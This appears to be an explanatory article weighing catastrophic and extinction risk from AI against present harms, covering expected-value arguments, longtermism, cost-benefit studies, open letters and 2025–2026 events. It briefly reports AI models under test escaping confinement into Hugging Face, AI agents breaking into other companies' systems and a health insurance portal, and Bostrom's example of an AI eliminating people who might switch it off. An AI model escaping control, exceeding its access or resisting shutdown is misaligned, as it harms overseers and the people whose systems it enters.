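# Catastrophic AI risk and present harms: which matters more, and whether extinction could ever be a relief

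## Background: two kinds of harm and four ways to compare them

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers matters most. Some put a possible future catastrophe first, including human extinction. Others put first the harm AI does today, such as wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition matches. The dispute is partly factual, since nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. It is also ethical, because people who agreed on every probability could still rank the two dangers differently.

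Some people also claim that human extinction could come as a relief if the harms that AI does to society grow unchecked. This is a conditional claim about the quality of the future, so a person can hold it without predicting such a future or wanting anyone to die.

### The terms

- *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems, or the people using them, are already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, give the example of wage theft through the software that some employers use to manage their staff.
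- *Societal harms* are damage to institutions, work, freedom and social life, whether under way now or growing over the coming years. False content that wears down public trust is one of several that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists.
- *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills or ruins the lives of a large share of humanity. A pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help could be such an event.
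- *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny with AI surveillance so good that nobody could ever overthrow it would count, even if billions of people went on living under it.
- *Extinction risk* is the part of existential risk in which no humans survive. The stock example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's: an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips gets rid of people because they might switch it off, or because their bodies contain usable material.

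These categories overlap. Someone who loses a job to software suffers a present harm, and if enough people lose theirs, society suffers one too. A war that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Definitions of existential risk also differ slightly. Kasirzadeh, like the philosopher Toby Ord, ties the term to humanity, whereas Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under his definition, humans could die out without an existential catastrophe if worthy successors took their place.

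Writers on both sides blur these lines, and common terms such as "AI safety" make this easy to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that researchers often define the field as the prevention of harm from AI, which includes harm from biased software, but in practice reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the narrow use, a police algorithm that discriminates is not a safety problem. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to this use, and also to using "ethics" in a way that leaves out concern for future generations, which is an ethical position too.

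"Near-term" and "long-term" are no better. Bristow and colleagues note that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while a loss of control over AI might do serious damage within ten years. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping both terms because many experts by then expected the critical breakthrough in less than ten years.

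Even "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh separates four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. That last sense is a case of *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Her illustration is a medical chatbot. If it gives bad advice in 1% of consultations, and each such case costs $500,000 in liability claims, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The same sum allows a comparison between a certain harm and an unlikely one (the numbers here are invented):

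- Harm A will certainly injure 1,000 people: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected injuries.
- Harm B has one chance in 1,000 of injuring 10 million: 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected injuries.

By this measure, Harm B is ten times worse than Harm A, even though it will almost certainly never happen. But the result depends on the probability. If the chance of Harm B is really one in 100,000, its expected injuries fall to 100, and Harm A is worse.

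### Four questions in one

"Which is more serious?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Which would be worse if it happened?
2. Which is worse in expectation?
3. Which deserves the next unit of effort?
4. Which is the graver wrong by someone?

One way to compare the two kinds of harm is to ask which would be worse if it happened, leaving aside how likely it is. Most people on both sides would say extinction, since the death of eight billion people would be far worse than anything AI has done so far. The claim that extinction could be a relief challenges that answer for one kind of future.

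Expected harm depends on probability as well as severity, and much of the disagreement is about probability. Bristow and colleagues think the dispute stems partly from how likely people consider AI that nobody can control. One side expects it eventually if the technology keeps developing, and the other considers the chance negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) argues that extinction is unlikely, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and because people would have other AI systems to fight back with. He doesn't treat extinction as a small matter, but he worries more about humans using AI to oppress and kill one another.

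Where to put the next dollar or hour is a separate question, because it depends on what that dollar or hour would change. It may do more good against a modest harm with a known remedy than against a huge danger that nobody knows how to reduce. It may also do more good on a problem that almost everyone neglects than on one that thousands of people already work on.

Wrongdoing is a matter of conduct, so it depends on what someone knew, what they stood to gain, and whether the people at risk had any say. An asteroid that ended humanity would be the worst event in history, but no one would have done anything wrong. An employer plainly wrongs workers by setting software to cut minutes from their paid time, though the damage is far smaller.

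A person can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. An official might put the chance of extinction from AI at one in 1,000. With eight billion people alive, that comes to eight million expected deaths, more than she thinks present AI harms will cause, so she ranks extinction as worse both if it happens and in expectation. She still spends her budget on repairing a faulty benefits algorithm, because she knows how to repair it and knows of no way to use the money against extinction. She also judges that the firm that sold the algorithm despite its own engineers' warnings did a graver wrong than honest researchers who misjudge a hard problem. A colleague might think present harms are worse in expectation and yet give the next grant to work on extinction, because hardly anyone else funds it.

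Real people also treat these comparisons separately. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In the same sentence, Hinton added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He ranked the threats by size but did not say which one should get the next hour of work.

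### AI ethics and AI safety

The two camps usually go by the names of their research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, describes AI ethics as dealing mainly with present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use, and AI safety as dealing mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. He retells a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing, but he then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

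Bristow and colleagues regard the two-camp picture as a caricature. Many people fit neither camp. Both camps doubt the companies' commitment to responsibility, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues find that the camps differ in their values as well as in their estimates of probability. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and to seek the greatest total benefit, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to the people who now carry the heaviest burdens.

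The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It raised four concerns in a series of questions: propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. The first two are societal harms and the last two are existential risks, and the letter does not rank them.

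Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. The first work cited in the letter was their own paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter did not address three ongoing harms: worker exploitation and mass data theft, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. They put wrongdoing at the centre of their argument, writing that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

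"None" was too strong, because the letter's signatories had raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and had asked for watermarks on synthetic media (which the four critics welcomed) and for legal liability when AI causes harm. The reply by Gebru and her colleagues also blurs the categories by listing concentrated power as a present harm, since that concentration could amount to an existential catastrophe if it ever became permanent. The newsletter AI Snake Oil made a milder version of the criticism in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, which accepted misinformation, effects on work and safety as real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

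Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, given in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of the leading laboratories. The term "societal-scale" is broad enough to cover both extinction and pandemics, even though every pandemic so far has left most of humanity alive.

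The same press release includes a call to address the negative effects that people already feel. Hanna and Bender still objected, answering that the real threat was present harms, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Others declined to choose. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, endorsed the view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. She did so while sharing a statement against AI harms that Gebru had also signed.

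### September 2026

When the dispute resumed, the warnings came from inside AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI models under test had broken out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

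On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he did not call their safety work fake, but he called it inadequate to the pressure of the race and held that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The charge of gambling is about the companies' conduct and would stand even if the gamble paid off, so the ethics camp is not alone in asking who is wronging whom.

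Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, then put a number on the danger. CBS News quotes him in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Times Higher Education instead credited Coxon with a warning of a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon's post, which appears nearly in full in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, contains no percentage. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

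The mix-up changes the forecast, because Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while "the end of the decade" is only about four years away from September 2026. His figure is also a personal estimate about systems that do not yet exist. In a follow-up post, Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the best human minds, arising once AI systems build their own successors. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" for that.

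Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators standing access. Amodei still thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He used "catastrophic" broadly. He warned of "catastrophic damage" from a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents, and his nearest example was a takeover of the internet that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a grave societal harm, but it would not yet kill or ruin a large share of humanity. Amodei expected the damage to grow from there if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

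Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", with both companies approaching stock market listings, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, set out to answer that suspicion. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians could see the speed of progress without relying on the companies. In their letter to the society's president, they reported that AI now works at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They inferred that it is probably as strong in fields such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents, and called the situation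 an emergency. Their testimony is good evidence of what the systems can do, and it comes from people with no product to sell. It bears much less directly on the probability Hubinger was guessing at, that such systems will kill everyone.

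## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Suppose Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, and the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is only 1%. With about eight billion people alive, that is still 80 million expected deaths. The case for putting catastrophic risk first can rest on people who already exist, or it can also count everyone who might live later. The argument from present lives requires a probability that is more than tiny and some way of lowering it. The longtermist argument works with far smaller probabilities, but it depends on disputed claims about how many people will live in the future and whether their lives count.

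### Counting only people alive now

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does the sum for a small improvement. He was explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his colleague Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

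0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million lives

The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, as in a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by a thousandth of itself would lower it only to 4.995% and save about 410,000 expected lives. A fall of 0.1 percentage points from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as one from 5% to 4.9%, so people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on what a given cut is worth.

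Eight million is more than the recorded death toll of Covid-19, but it is an average over 999 cases in which the effort saves nobody and one in which it saves everybody. Gowers also puts the claim conditionally. He says he is no expert and doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and he offers no evidence that mathematicians can achieve such a cut.

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, for instance when they set safety rules for cars. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting mainly from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics), they put an average American's chance of dying in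 such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1%. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their main calculation then runs as follows:

1. A ten-year package of measures costs the US government less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe kills at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
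3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes only at the end of the decade, a discount of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions deliberately harsh. With a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

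The first step is the weak one, because nobody has measured the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Most of the money would also go to biological defence, such as prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which they think would be worth funding even if it only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so the case for the whole package doesn't establish that the AI spending is worthwhile by itself. But on the same harsh assumptions, $10 billion would only have to lower the decade's chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to pay for itself.

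Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. By that standard it is worth $100,000 to spare someone a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that sum anyone should actually pay depends on how far money reduces the risk. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies this equation:

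spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1% and a low effectiveness of 0.01, spending comes to 1.8% of consumption.

The full model gives much larger answers. Its baseline is a one-off extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

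| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending.

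The result therefore depends on guesses about effectiveness, and no one has data on those. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion* of the paper, praised its boldness and simplicity but pointed to huge uncertainty about the underlying numbers. Jones told Gilson (2026), who reported on the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allot about $1 billion a year to AI. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Shulman and Thornley priced proposed projects, while Jones asked what safety would be worth if money could buy it. Still, the two papers agree on little beyond the need to spend more.

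Counting only present people can also support taking the risk. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what chance of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. Everyone alive today will die anyway, so a technology that might kill them early but might also greatly extend their lives can be a reasonable bet for them. The present-lives argument therefore supports spending on safety better than it supports slowing AI down. Someone who also cares about later generations will like the bet much less, because those generations would never exist if AI killed everyone.

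### Adding the people who come later

If only present lives count, a war that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everybody. Derek Parfit (1984) thought this a serious mistake. In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* he compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 8.1 billion dead, and extinction would kill about 82 million more. Parfit supposed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between that war and extinction, which psychologists have since tested. But he believed the second difference was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible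 history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

The comparison assumes the survivors of the 99% war recover. David Thorstad, in a post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, thinks they could and probably would. He makes this concession even though he rejects much of what other philosophers conclude from Parfit's example. If the survivors never recovered, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between it and extinction would disappear.

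Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost future happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the lost future achievements, regardless of how many people the future would have held.

For anyone who does want a number, the usual starting point is an estimate that Bostrom published in 2013. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living about a century:

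10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Bostrom's estimate is ten thousand trillion lives, more than a million for every person now alive. He meant it as a lower bound on what is possible, since it leaves out any settlement of space.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses such numbers to argue for strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) gives the core reasoning, that the expected number of future people is enormous and that what happens to people matters equally whenever it happens. To argue from there for preventing extinction, a longtermist usually adds that future lives will be good on the whole, and that a future with more good lives is better.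 People who think extinction could be a relief deny that those lives would be good.

Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. They weight the number of lives in each scenario by its probability, so the largest scenario dominates the expected total. An even chance that there will be no future people only halves that total, while a one-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² lives to it.

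If Gowers's calculation uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves ten trillion expected lives instead of eight million. People now alive make up less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶. A cut a million times smaller, one chance in a billion, would still save ten million expected lives. If a life counts the same whenever it is lived, no present harm, however terrible, is on this scale.

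Greaves and MacAskill compare long-term projects with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometres wide would lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, that saves about 300,000 lives per $100. In Mathers's (2025) forum thread, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the economist Philip Trammell described asteroids as a cautious choice of example because the effect is small but fairly precisely known.

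The number of future lives is much less certain, and it determines whether asteroid detection or bednets save more lives per dollar. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives instead of 10²⁴, asteroid detection saves about 0.003 lives per $100, and bednets save nine times as many. The same $1.2 billion spent on AI safety would save more lives than bednets if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 33 billion. Nobody can observe whether a project has achieved a reduction that small, though it sounds easy to achieve.

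Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument implies policies too extreme for a democracy to adopt. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would throw out any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

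A convinced longtermist need not always put catastrophe first. Bostrom proposed that anyone trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule from within strong longtermism, arguing that many other ways of improving the far future have comparable expected value.

### Harm that nobody can repair

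A city that arrests the wrong man because of a faulty facial match can release him, compensate him and stop using the software, though it can't give him back his weeks in a cell. Some victims of present harms die, and for them the harm is as final as extinction would be. But other people can still find the fault, punish whoever concealed it and protect the next person, which nobody could do after extinction.

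Because extinction is permanent, humanity can't learn to avoid it by trial and error, which is how engineers made aircraft safe. Permanence also makes delay more dangerous. A government that puts off reforming an unjust benefits system for ten years inflicts ten more years of injustice, but it can still reform the system afterwards. If it puts off dealing with an extinction risk and is unlucky, it can't correct the mistake. Jones cites a similar finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if the harm it causes is irreversible.

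This is a reason to prioritize permanent losses in general, including a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. It doesn't measure how bad a permanent loss would be, which depends on whether the lost future would have been worth having.

### People who may never exist

Many people reject the idea that we owe anything to those who will never be born. If humanity dies out in 2035, the children who would have been born in 2135 will never exist, so none of them loses a life or has grounds for complaint.

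Anyone who accepts this must leave Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives out of the calculation, but Gowers's eight million, Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion and Jones's 15.8% still apply. The case for putting catastrophe first survives, but it becomes much more conditional. Almost any cut in the risk outranks almost anything else if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, but if the number is eight billion, preventing extinction is one very large good among others. Its rank then depends on how likely extinction is and how much an effort changes that likelihood.

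Parfit pointed out that large policy choices affect who gets born, because they change who meets whom and when people have children. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that kills thousands of people several centuries later. Most of those victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so it is hard to claim that the government made them worse off. Parfit was still sure that there must be a moral objection to the policy, though he admitted that he hadn't found the principle behind it.

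If we had duties only to people whom our choices make worse off, the risky policy would be permissible, and few people would accept that. A more moderate position is that only people who exist at some point have claims on us. On this view, the risky policy is wrong, but extinction still has no future victims. People who care about unfinished science and justice for their own sake can still regret extinction, because their regret is not on behalf of the unborn.

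### If later centuries are dangerous too

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full, but he denies that we should expect so many of them. His *High risk, low reward* uses a model from Ord in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction each century. It then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and about an 11% chance of surviving ten. The chances of surviving through each future century add up to four, so humanity's expected future is four centuries long, even if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years. With a risk of 0.1% per century, it would be 999 centuries long.

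Now suppose that someone halves the risk in this century, from 20% to 10%, and leaves later centuries as they were. If humanity survives this century, it will have had that century and can expect four more, which makes five:

- Before: 0.8 × 5 = 4 centuries
- After: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 centuries

The gain is half a century, and even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points gains 0.005 centuries, or half a year. At ten billion lives per century, that is about 50 million lives, roughly ten million of them in this century. With Bostrom's figure, the same cut would save ten trillion lives.

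This is awkward for anyone who believes both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because persistent high risk makes the expected future short. Assuming that future centuries will be better raises the value of reducing risk only a little. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half as much as the present century.

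Reducing the risk is worth far more if the danger soon passes, because a long future could follow. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the same cut from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should go to great lengths to survive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and might do better to enjoy the time left.

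Thorstad examines the hope that growing wisdom or growing wealth will end the danger, and he finds the evidence for both thin. He leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end it, as too large a subject for one paper, which is a big omission in a dispute about AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that either superintelligence is impossible or humanity has to survive its arrival only once. Hubinger's warning can naturally be read this way, since it was about one transition rather than a danger that returns every century. The reply adds that a benign superintelligence might then neutralise the other risks for good, but offers this only as a possibility.

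Thorstad has conceded that a one-in-a-million chance of a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety is enough to restore astronomical value on many assumptions. How much value it restores again depends on the size of the future. If 10¹⁶ lives follow two dangerous centuries, that chance adds about eight million expected lives to Gowers's cut, which doubles his figure. If 10²⁴ lives follow, it adds 800 trillion. Whether such small chances should govern a decision is a separate dispute.

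Thorstad describes his approach as "shedding zeroes". Each correction makes the estimate smaller, but he doesn't expect any one objection to settle the matter. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) corrects three errors he finds in longtermist calculations. One, as Mathers summarises it, is assuming that populations will grow to fill the available resources, although fertility has fallen as countries have become richer. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the same thread that low fertility is unlikely to last, since selection favours people who have more children, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

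The present-lives argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. Almost all of Gowers's eight million people will have died before the next century's dangers arrive, so those dangers don't change how much a safer decade is worth to them.

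## The case for putting present harms first

Nobody will ever be able to name the eight million people in Gowers's sum, whereas a man who sits in a cell because of a false facial match has a name and a lawyer. People who put present harms first start from cases like his, and they make at least five separate arguments:

1. Present harms are certain, and a catastrophe is not.
2. Present harms have identifiable victims.
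3. Someone is doing wrong now, and courts and regulators can hold them to account.
4. The burden falls on people who are already badly off.
5. We learn from acting on harms that we can observe.

Most people who argue this way still think future dangers matter. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) want to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp also accept that long-term risks are real but object to how longtermists weigh them. Hanna and Bender go further and call the danger of extinction imaginary.

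### Four harms of 2025 and 2026

Character.AI runs chatbots that play invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her case. That September, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had also died by suicide, sued as well. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in four states, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. The company announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

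Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use hiring software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. He is over 40 and alleges that the software discriminates by age, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his case. Her order cited Workday's statement that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Nobody has established how many of those rejections were unfair.

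New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan, after facial recognition software picked out his photograph. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case against him was dismissed in July.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have also begun to do damage. Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other companies' systems, and one of OpenAI's had broken into the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. These break-ins are present harms, and they are also what people who fear losing control of AI have been warning about.

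### Certain harm and possible harm

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories instead thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable breakthrough. They argued that present harms should come first because AI was already causing them and people could start to reduce them at once.

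This was a fair reading in 2023, but it fits 2026 much less well. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. By Lazar and colleagues' test, anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate should be demanding drastic action against extinction. Their argument still works for someone who thinks Hubinger is badly wrong about the timing.

Hanna and Bender set extinction aside for a different reason in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that language models have no understanding and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That description no longer fits systems that work at the level of the best mathematicians. In May 2026, Bender still dismissed the companies' warnings as "unsubstantiated claims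 of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The companies have since substantiated much of what they claimed about AI's power, but not the prediction that it will kill everyone.

Certainty also matters less than it seems to in an expected-value calculation. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 times worse in expectation than a present harm that will certainly kill 10,000. The certain harm is worse only if the chance of extinction is below about one in 800,000.

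Müller and Spielkamp distrust all such calculations because the probability of an AI catastrophe is a personal judgement about an event without precedent, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads can be estimated from repeated trials. They also object that future generations outweigh every present concern. That objection doesn't apply to the calculation above, which counts only people alive now, but the 1% figure in it is still a guess.

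Lazar and colleagues also argue that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help will probably be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and sooner. That seems right, but it shifts attention from one catastrophic risk to another, such as people using AI to start a pandemic, and does little to help Williams or Mobley.

### Victims with names

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would send large amounts of money for her, but hardly anyone would donate on learning that, without a new sales tax, hospitals would decay and slightly more patients would die. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, uses the example to distinguish identified lives from statistical ones. Someone deciding whom to help can pick out an identified person in advance. A statistical person,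 in the strictest sense, is someone nobody could pick out even afterwards. For example, after a whole population has been vaccinated, there may be no fact about who would otherwise have died.

Public spending decisions can depend on whether this preference is more than a feeling. Some ethicists argue that a limited AIDS budget in Africa should go to prevention if that saves more lives, because a statistical life is just as real as any other. Others would give priority to people who are already ill, even if fewer people survive overall.

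The best-developed defence of the second answer comes from contractualism, the theory that we should act in ways we could justify to others on grounds they couldn't reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives the example of a train that will run over an unconscious man unless a bystander stops it, which would make the passengers late. She should stop it no matter how many passengers there are, because each would suffer only their own delay, even if the total were enormous.

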